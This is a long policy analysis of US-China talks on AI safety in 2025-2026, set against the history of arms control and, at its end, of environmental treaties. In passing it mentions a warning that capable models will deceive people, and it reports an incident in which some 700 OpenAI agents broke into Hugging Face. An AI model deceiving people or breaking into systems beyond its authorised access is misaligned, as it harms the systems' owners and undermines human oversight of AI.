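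China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates its launch to February 2025, while MIRI dates it to June. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". State-backed testing has also expanded. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a think tank under the industry ministry added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. The think tank has since invited companies to register for a new round of assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions that the science of such tests is still immature, both in China and elsewhere.

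Some Chinese developers now do more about severe risks than they did two years ago. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in autumn 2026 that Moonshot had curbed offensive cyber uses of its Kimi model, that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and that ByteDance had a new safety department. But commercial priorities seem to dominate. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, found that many companies at the July conference were more concerned with making AI cheaper to run.

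### Is Beijing's concern sincere?

Those who believe that China is seriously worried about AI's risks can point to its consistent statements. In 2023, its UN ambassador told the Security Council that humanity must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". They can also point to Concordia AI's finding, cited in a Jewish World Review column, that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. The column concludes that Chinese officials already take the risks seriously but suspect that safety is a pretext for holding China back.

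MIRI's collection of statements is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because MIRI wants an international agreement and chose the statements to show that China is open to one. The starkest warnings also come from scholars, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who talks about human extinction. Officials mostly speak of loss of control in general terms and also call for development.

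The sceptical reading is that Beijing wants influence among developing countries, access to better chips and slower American progress in AI, and uses safety to justify asking for them. WAICO fits this reading, and so does Xi's habit of linking safety with opposition to American dominance. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the Communist Party treats advanced AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and competition between great powers. If so, the party might welcome any agreement that restrained American companies more than Chinese ones.

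The two readings are compatible, because a government can fear an accident and still want its rival to bear most of the burden of preventing one. Both readings predict most of what China has done, such as making speeches, proposing UN institutions and publishing voluntary standards, so more actions of this kind would not settle the dispute.

China would give better evidence of its sincerity by giving up an advantage without American concessions. The government could make developers pass tests for biological and cyber risks before releasing a model's weights, and then block a popular model that failed. It could report a serious accident at a Chinese laboratory to Washington while the chip controls were still in force. It could also offer to let foreigners check that it was complying with a limit on training. If China made each of these steps conditional on chips, or dropped its safety rules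 whenever they slowed a leading company, the sceptics would have the better case. Z.ai's staged release and Moonshot's cyber restrictions are weak evidence of sincerity, because the companies made those decisions and neither shows what the government would demand of a company that refused.

### What the United States asks for

American aims are harder to summarise because the president and his negotiators emphasise different things. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that America rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He apparently meant that the Department of Justice can prosecute misuse after it happens. But Roytburg points out that in the same week Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was proposing a formal alert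 system to China.

These positions are consistent if the administration mainly objects to rules that other countries could impose on American companies. It refused to sign the Paris statement and voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, but it accepted a channel with China that leaves American developers free to continue their work.

In May, Bessent told CNBC (2026) that America could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", and that their purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent doubted there would be discussions if China were ahead. Bessent also wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI safety and then spread them to the rest of the world, which is roughly what Cai says China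 would refuse.

Bessent treats America's lead in AI as a condition of the talks, so his government is unlikely to accept terms that would shrink it. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" in AI, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), on Senator Jim Banks's website. AsiaOne reported that after the Shenzhen summit in November, he described the lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. China has the opposite incentive, to close the gap. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, the follower accepts limits only after it has caught up.

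### What the United States requires at home

In June 2026, the US government moved towards checking AI models before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

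The American government has also used its existing export control powers to restrict AI models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, officials restricted foreign access to it and to the more capable Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. By mid-July, the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to Brookings.

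These measures show that an administration hostile to regulation will restrain an American company when it sees a danger to national security. They also raise the same doubts that Americans have about China. A voluntary framework can end whenever the president loses interest. The June order kept a powerful tool from foreigners, which gave America an advantage as well as making it safer. Anthropic has since shared Mythos with about 150 organisations in 15 countries so that they can repair their software, but none is Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether Washington is restricting the model to protect the world or to keep it for America and its friends.

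The test proposed for Beijing also applies to Washington. America would show that it puts safety above its lead if it delayed a leading model over a risk of losing control while a Chinese competitor was close behind, or if it told China about an embarrassing accident at an American laboratory. Trump has said that he does not want guardrails that might cause America to lose its lead, so by his own account the lead comes first for now.

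Congress is divided, though not along party lines. Semafor interviewed three senators about the talks in May. James Lankford, a Republican, supported them because he wanted some kind of international agreement. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, expected them to lead to intellectual property theft and did not trust China. Other members are more hostile, including Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest. Some legislators want even tougher chip controls, which would leave a president less to offer Beijing.

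Testing attracts more interest. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back* describes a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, and several state laws whose general approach is to review models before deployment. It proposes that independent auditors check every model for cyber risks, bioweapons and loss of human control. Companies that host foreign open models would have to make sure those models had passed American tests. This would close a gap in domestic regulation, but it would also subject Chinese companies to an American standard.

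The American public seems more willing than its president to accept slower progress on AI. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and SCSP, 80 per cent of adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The result does not show how many would still hold that view if China took the lead.

### Why the 2024 talks produced little

The two governments tried once before to hold a dialogue on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but it failed largely because they came to discuss different things. Singer writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Brookings also blames this mismatch for the talks drifting into politics and trade.

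The makeup of the delegations was probably not the whole problem, since the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists Chinese participants from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator as well as from foreign policy bodies. Who led the Chinese delegation may matter more. Geopolitechs notes that the foreign ministry put its department for North America in charge rather than the one for arms control, which suggests Beijing saw the meeting as part of its wider quarrel with Washington.

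The public statements afterwards support this. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that American officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. A week later, the Singapore research school RSIS (2024) predicted that export controls would remain a source of tension and that nobody could fully separate AI from the rest of the US-China relationship.

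The Geneva talks may still have been useful. Concordia AI credits them with leading to the statement on nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi made that November. According to Brookings, however, each country had already decided for its own reasons to keep humans in charge, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. If Brookings is right, the statement is poor evidence that dialogue can change what either government does.

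By 2026 the danger was easier to see. In April, Anthropic's Mythos found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for years, and Bessent was soon working with American banks to repair their systems. CICIR, a leading Chinese foreign policy institute, cited Mythos as an example of rapidly growing risks. Cyberattacks by criminals threaten both countries' banks, and each government can see this without trusting the other. Singer adds that China has invested more in safety research since Geneva, so its experts have more to discuss.

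More senior officials also now lead the talks: a vice-premier and a Treasury secretary. But both are economic officials, so the talks could again lack the right expertise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a body that can test models and has authority over national security and diplomacy. The dispute over chips also remains. Singer and Brookings both want to keep it out of the dialogue, but the two governments have placed AI under their trade negotiations, where export controls are hard to ignore.

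### The two agendas compared

The table shows what each government wants on the main subjects. Where a government has not stated a position, the entry relies on scholars close to the debate and is labeled accordingly.

| Subject | China | United States | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Cooperation against cyberattacks and terrorism, with no curbs on open models (scholars) | Keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists | Same fear, but a conflict over open models |
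| Incidents | A channel with common definitions and mutual reporting (scholars) | Alerts about incidents that threaten national security | A channel without working rules |
| Military use | Human control, extended to other nuclear powers (scholars) | Human involvement in major operations | The principle, at least for nuclear weapons |
| Loss of control | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Research and testing, with no agreed limits |
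| Chips | Looser export controls | Controls that preserve the lead | None |
| Role of the UN | Main channel for global rules | No international control of AI | None |

Open models complicate what looks like the easiest subject for an agreement, misuse by non-state actors. Almost all the leading Chinese models are open, and users can remove their safeguards. If America wants to keep the most powerful models from criminals, it will eventually want China to stop releasing some of them openly. Brookings expects Beijing to see such pressure as an attempt to weaken Chinese companies, and notes that American policy also encourages open models.

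Open models are also useful for defence. When some 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards stopped its staff from using closed American models to respond. According to Roytburg, they used an open Chinese model instead. A narrower agreement might avoid this dispute. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, one contributor sees a "small but genuine possibility" that the two countries could agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would make bioweapons harder to build whichever model a terrorist used.

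Reporting incidents requires less agreement about the future of AI. Sun, the Tsinghua scholar, told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires only that both sides admit they are vulnerable, not that they have strategic trust. But an alert might go unanswered. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

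The two governments are further apart on loss of control than their language suggests. ChinaTechNews.com reported that Bessent spoke in November of keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of AI, which is nearly Xi's wording. Both governments could probably agree to compare testing methods if they withheld the prompts and specialist data that would help an attacker. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He sees an idea that has become American policy as an obstacle. China also has reason to hesitate, because its companies would need time to meet strict tests while they are trying to catch up.

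The disagreement over the UN's role is partly about who writes the rules. China has more support among developing countries than among America and its allies, while America has more influence in direct talks, where it can use its lead in AI. The two could still reach a bilateral agreement, since Beijing already takes part in talks outside the UN. But the dispute makes Washington unlikely to let a UN body turn such an agreement into rules for all countries.

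Chips are the hardest subject because each side's demand threatens what the other most wants to keep. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while their country developed its own. Loosening the rules for that chip alone would be a small concession. Washington would probably have to offer better chips, or the machines that make them, to interest Beijing in a limit on frontier AI. But China could keep the chips and later break its promise of restraint, and both Singer and Brookings reject any such exchange. Beijing has little reason to accept a limit that would hold it in second place while America kept its export controls and its larger stock of chips.

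## How did arms control deal with rivals who stayed out or cheated?

Governments have negotiated with their rivals about weapons for more than a century, and some states have refused to join agreements, joined late, cheated in secret or left. Japan was a rising power in 1922 when it accepted a treaty that kept its battle fleet at three-fifths the size of America's, but it gave notice twelve years later that it would leave. The table lists the cases most relevant to AI.

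| Agreement | States it bound | Outside or cheating | What that state gained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Japan, after leaving at the end of 1936 | Freedom to build larger battleships | Naval race, then war |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | None | Soviet Union | Its own atomic bomb in 1949 | Never began |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, later over 100 others | China, France | Years of further tests in the atmosphere | Members' tests moved underground |
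| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nearly all states | China and France until 1992; India, Israel and Pakistan still | Freedom from its rules | Nine nuclear powers today |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Most states | Soviet Union, secretly | Weapons it never used | Exposed by defectors |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | None | Nothing | Fewer dangerous encounters |
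| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States, Soviet Union, later Russia | China; Russia, according to Washington | Missiles that the treaty banned | United States left in 2019 |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Over 160 states | United States, Russia, China | Freedom to keep and use mines | Five members began to leave in 2025 |
| New START, 2010 | United States, Russia | China | Freedom to expand its arsenal | Expired in February 2026 |

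### Accepting second place

After the First World War, the American, British and Japanese navies all had large shipbuilding programmes. The American secretary of state opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by naming the ships that each country should scrap. Three months later, the delegates signed a treaty that limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

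Japan's admirals had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would force the Americans to shrink their fleet. He also won a concession from the United States and Britain, which agreed not to fortify most of their Pacific islands any further. Historian Roger Dingman explains for the U.S. Naval Institute that an American fleet crossing the ocean would be weaker without forward bases, which improved Japan's chances in the battle both navies were planning for.

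The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not limit the number of cruisers, so the American, British and Japanese navies competed in those instead. In 1930 they agreed in London that Japan could have almost 70 per cent of the American tonnage in smaller warships, but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. This compromise split the Japanese navy. Opponents of the compromise gradually forced its supporters out of influential positions, and the prime minister who had pushed it through died after being shot. Japan then demanded equality, which the Americans and British refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, according to the UK Parliament's treaty records. Under the treaty's terms, notice from one member ended it for all members two years later.

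Japan was now free to build the Yamato class, the biggest battleships in the world. Dingman thinks Japan spent too much on them and neglected intelligence and anti-submarine warfare. The United States had already approved more than a hundred new ships. Japan's prime minister had warned in 1930 that his country could not win a naval race with the United States.

Japan accepted the ratio while its leaders believed that an unlimited race would leave it further behind. China might accept an unequal limit on AI for the same reason, especially if it came with a concession as useful as the freeze on Pacific bases. But Beijing has much less reason to agree if it expects to catch up, and even if it agreed, a later government could reverse the decision, as Japan's did.

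### Who disarms first

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. Its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, set out the conditions in a speech to a United Nations commission, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with uranium ore. Violators would face punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once this system was working.

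Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. Either order would have exposed one side during the transition. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb programme while America still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, America would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them. The United States hurt its case by testing a bomb 17 days after Baruch's speech, as *The Beginnings of the Cold War* notes.

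In November, Stalin approved an offer of permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by David Holloway, cautions that this does not mean Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. He had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says the Americans were nearly as rigid. They disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the overall plan.

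The commission backed the plan by ten votes to none at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council over a Soviet veto. Baruch had said that another country might need several years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, a little over three years after his speech.

When the leading state offers to give up its advantage last, as the United States did in the Baruch Plan, its rival has to trust it first. An American proposal for China to open its data centres to inspection while export controls stayed in force would have the same flaw. A fairer sequence might not have saved the Baruch Plan, though, because Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the terms.

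### Starting without China and France

In November 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated a permanent ban. France was not part of the arrangement and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961 and conducted 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Moscow later cited French tests as one of its reasons for resuming its own.

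The pace of these tests suggests that the Soviet Union had prepared them during the pause. The United States resumed underground testing within weeks, but President Kennedy waited until April 1962 to resume atmospheric testing. The Soviet Union thus gained a head start of several months in atmospheric testing through breakout, a sudden advance by a party that had promised restraint.

Negotiations on a full nuclear test ban failed over inspections. The United States first asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory, came down to eight or ten, and would have considered five, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three (National Security Archive, 2003). He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found out how weak his country was. Inspections were needed because underground tests are hard to tell from small earthquakes. In 1963 the negotiators left out underground tests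 and agreed in 12 days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, without inspections.

Kennedy also hoped that the treaty would stop China from getting the bomb, or at least isolate it. He had his envoy ask Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. China saw the treaty as directed against it, refused to sign, and tested its first bomb in October 1964. It continued to test in the atmosphere until 1980, and France until 1974.

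The treaty still did much of what the public wanted, because its members had caused most of the fallout. Between 1953 and 1958 they exploded 231 bombs in the atmosphere. A later American government study tentatively linked fallout from 1950s tests to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The ban did little to slow the arms race, since the superpowers made underground testing routine.

China and France also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 at first. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-linked body, check that they use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the recognised nuclear powers promise not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The preamble, in UNODA's *Treaty on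 the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, justifies this bargain on the grounds that more nuclear-armed states would make nuclear war more likely. Each member therefore also benefits from its neighbours' promises.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. China and France met that condition, so they could join later as nuclear powers. France said it would behave as if it had joined. China denounced the treaty and reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. Both joined in 1992, and neither had to give up any weapons. France deposited its papers in London on 3 August, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1993). India, which first tested in 1974, would have to disarm to join and has still not done so.

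In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since American promises to defend allies and the difficulty of building a bomb also kept the number down. Membership also doesn't guarantee restraint. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

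### A member that cheated in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspections. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation that helped make weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The Soviet biological weapons programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people.

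In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the army was responsible for the deaths.

The Soviet Union gained little from cheating. It never used its biological weapons in war, and the United States, which had abandoned its own in 1969, could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Some of the Soviet program's scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to show that it wasn't.

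The two governments took verification more seriously in the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, signed in 1991 and 2010. Under New START, the later treaty, each side could make 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. The hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at a base carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed under covers. The hosts could not predict which missile the inspectors would pick, so they risked being caught if they lied about any of them. Both sides also gave each missile and bomber its own identification number and notified each other when they moved one.

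*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of what such agreements can teach AI negotiators, describes on-site inspection and monitoring as crucial to the START treaties' effectiveness. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification since the Second World War, but only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements that required it.

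### Limits on two countries and the rise of a third

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with inspectors watching. The right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied.

China never joined the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2017 the head of the US Pacific Command told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member. President Trump named both Russia and China when he announced that he would leave the treaty, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. The legal ground was Russian cheating, but China gave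 Washington a reason to welcome the exit, since American forces in Asia had no comparable land-based missiles.

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. In 2020, the first Trump administration tried to make Chinese participation a condition of extending the treaty. China declined, and Biden and Putin later extended it without China. But the pandemic had already halted inspections, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. *Governing dual-use technologies* concludes from New START that an agreement between two countries can avoid the gridlock of a larger one but may fail when relations between the two break down.

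New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. Russia has said it will keep to the old limits as long as the United States does, but Washington has never formally answered.

China argued for years that the two larger nuclear powers should make deep cuts before it joined any talks. In November 2026, Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to begin a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they announced no steps towards limits, but that Xi's statement did not repeat the demand for cuts first. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons if China stopped building more.

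The gap in size between the American, Russian and Chinese nuclear arsenals makes a deal hard. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, cites American figures of about 3,700 warheads for the United States (in 2023), 4,600 for Russia and more than 600 for China, which may pass 1,000 by 2030. The larger powers will not come down to China's level, and China has never accepted the inspections that a limit on warheads would require. Lewis therefore proposes that each country simply pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which satellites can count. The last totals that America and Russia exchanged, from September 2022, were 659 and 540, and Lewis puts China at about 492, so none of the three would have to scrap any missiles or bombers.

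Lewis admits that his pledge, which is meant to gain time for talks, would not stop China from adding warheads. A ceiling on AI computing power set slightly above present levels would be just as easy to accept. But AI companies are expanding so fast that they would soon reach it, and the argument about who may grow would then begin.

### A ban without the great powers

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids members to use, make or keep anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The members destroyed tens of millions of mines, and casualties fell sharply for some years. The United States also came close to following the rules, and did not use such mines for most of that period.

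The mine ban weakened when a country outside it became a direct threat to some of its members. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia laid mines on a huge scale. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, began to withdraw from the ban. Their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that their most likely enemy was using. States that feel safe can therefore be willing to give up a weapon that their rivals keep, but they may want it back if they start to feel threatened.

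A norm like the one against landmines can change the behaviour of outsiders who have little use for the weapon. Frontier AI is far more valuable to China and the United States than landmines are, so smaller countries that agreed on limits for AI would probably find it harder to shame those two into joining.

### Small agreements between enemies

Rivals have had more lasting success with agreements that don't limit their military strength. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other at sea, and in 1967 two of them collided in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required captains to keep their distance, and set signals for announcing dangerous manoeuvres. Naval officers met every year to review what had gone wrong, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and dangerous encounters became less common.

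The United States and China set up maritime safety talks in 1998 but did not agree on comparable rules for encounters. In 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and China held the American crew for 11 days. China cancelled the talks in 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and resumed them in 2024. It also broke off nuclear arms control talks after a single meeting in November 2023 because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. China could likewise suspend an AI incident channel in a crisis, when the two countries would most need it.

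The United States made a rival's nuclear weapons safer by helping the Soviet Union with permissive action links, coded locks that guard against unauthorised use. The Americans could show how the locks worked in principle without giving the Soviets access to American warheads. When China asked for similar help in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about the design of American weapons.

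AI safety methods raise a similar problem because some of them, for example human feedback, can train a model to follow any government's values. RAND acknowledges that China's researchers would probably discover most American methods eventually, but thinks even a few months' delay could be valuable.

### How far AI resembles a weapon

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, finds that researchers draw on arms control agreements such as the INF Treaty, START and the Biological Weapons Convention, as well as on civil aviation, climate science and finance.

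One difference between AI and weapons is AI's civilian value. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or health care, while a country that gives up advanced AI loses new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth along with the military uses. They therefore call AI disarmament a "nonstarter". That is too strong for a limit on use, or for a short pause in which everyone keeps the models they have, but the loss of these benefits explains why countries would give up much more in a long pause than under a cap on warheads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty faced a similar problem, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The treaty allows nuclear power but requires inspections.

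Goldstein and Salib propose that the two countries share AI instead of limiting it. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could let its rival catch up immediately. To keep either side from handing over an inferior copy, they propose a joint laboratory with the world's best researchers and most computing power. Both countries could use its models. Baruch similarly wanted his atomic authority to lead the world in its field so that it could recognise misuse. Both plans require governments to forgo better projects of their own. The Soviet Union would not do so in 1946, and Bessent treats America's lead as a condition for even talking.

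Private companies develop frontier AI, whereas governments commission nearly all nuclear weapons and warships. A government could sign an agreement without knowing what its own companies are doing, so it would need the power to inspect and stop them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 offers a useful precedent because it opens private chemical plants to international inspectors. America and China have both shown that they can restrict AI companies. The harder problem is that a company's ordinary business can hide a forbidden project, as the manufacture of medicines hid Biopreparat's weapons work.

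Visibility matters even more, because arms control worked best on things that outsiders could detect, such as battleships, missile silos and explosions in the atmosphere. Negotiators avoided hard cases by leaving out underground tests or counting missiles instead of stockpiled warheads. In AI, the nearest equivalent to these detectable weapons and tests is computing hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concentrates on development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because rules on such development look relatively easy to check. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but cannot show whether it is training a forbidden model or running a shopping website. A finished model also fits on a few storage drives, so a party could claim to have destroyed one and keep a copy.

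AI also changes faster than weapons did. Negotiators spent about eight years on the test ban and nine on the first START treaty. The Washington treaty scheduled a conference on new technology for eight years after it came into force, and in the meantime aircraft carriers were becoming more important than the battleships its ratio covered. AI models change so much within months that a number fixed for eight years would soon limit the wrong thing. An AI agreement would need technical staff who could revise its thresholds every few months, and a government might hesitate to sign if it could not predict what they would decide.

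The last difference is whether a state that falls behind can recover. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races, which have a finish line and a permanent winner, from indefinite ones, in which any lead can be reversed. They call the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War indefinite, since each country could always respond to the other's new ships by building more of its own. They consider the AI race indefinite too, and conclude that America must stay ahead at all times, because China might use even a brief advantage to attack Taiwan.

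The same premise also supports a more hopeful conclusion, because a victim of cheating in an indefinite race has time to respond. America resumed nuclear testing after the Soviet Union abandoned the test moratorium in 1961, and years of secret Soviet work on biological weapons did not decide the Cold War. An AI agreement could survive some cheating if a few months' lead remains useful but not decisive. But the arms control record offers little reassurance if AI begins to improve itself so quickly that the first state to break out wins permanently, because none of the cheats in that record could have won that way.

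### Which lessons carry over

States can usefully start an agreement without a rival if they cause most of the danger, as the members of the test ban did. This is largely the case for rules on testing AI models and protecting them from theft, since American companies build the most capable systems. The INF Treaty and New START suggest that limits on the members' own strength are much harder to maintain while an outsider grows stronger. Both treaties lasted for years, but American leaders became less willing to accept limits shared only with Russia as China built up its forces. An AI pause without China would probably come under the same pressure within months.

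States that start an agreement without a rival should make it attractive for the rival to join later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did this for China and France by counting them as nuclear powers from the start, and both eventually joined. But the treaty's cutoff date for nuclear-power status also excluded India from that status. If an AI agreement gave special rights to whoever had reached a certain capability by a set date, states just below that level would have a strong incentive to race towards it before the deadline.

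Negotiators can make an agreement easier to verify by limiting only what they can monitor. In 1963, nuclear negotiators could not agree on inspections, so they banned only the tests they could detect without them. AI negotiators could begin with very large training runs in known data centres and leave smaller projects for later. They would have to accept that some dangerous work might move to projects the agreement did not cover, as nuclear testing moved underground.

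The Incidents at Sea Agreement is probably the closest model for what China and the United States are attempting now. It specified exactly which signal a captain should send, and it did not require the American and Soviet navies to trust each other or be equal in strength. The AI incident channel has no such instructions yet. Both countries' laboratories could also send engineers to an annual review of accidents, as the navies sent officers.

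## How did agreements on ozone and climate bring reluctant states in?

Environmental negotiators constantly have to recruit reluctant states, because nearly every country burns fuel and uses refrigerants, and each has a reason to free ride on the others' cuts in pollution. No court can make a sovereign state join a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties would hold only because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He called such treaties self-enforcing in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) and gave a simpler version of the argument, which needs only arithmetic, in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998).

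### Why only some states join

Suppose there are ten identical states. Restraint costs a state 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If z states restrain themselves, the payoffs are

z − 3.5 for a state that restrains itself, and z for a state that does not.

A state that shows restraint alone gives up 3.5 to gain 1, so no state does so without a treaty. Treaty members decide together, and restraint leaves them better off as a group only if there are at least four of them.

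| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, because restraint would bring −0.5 and they give it up | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | No outsiders |

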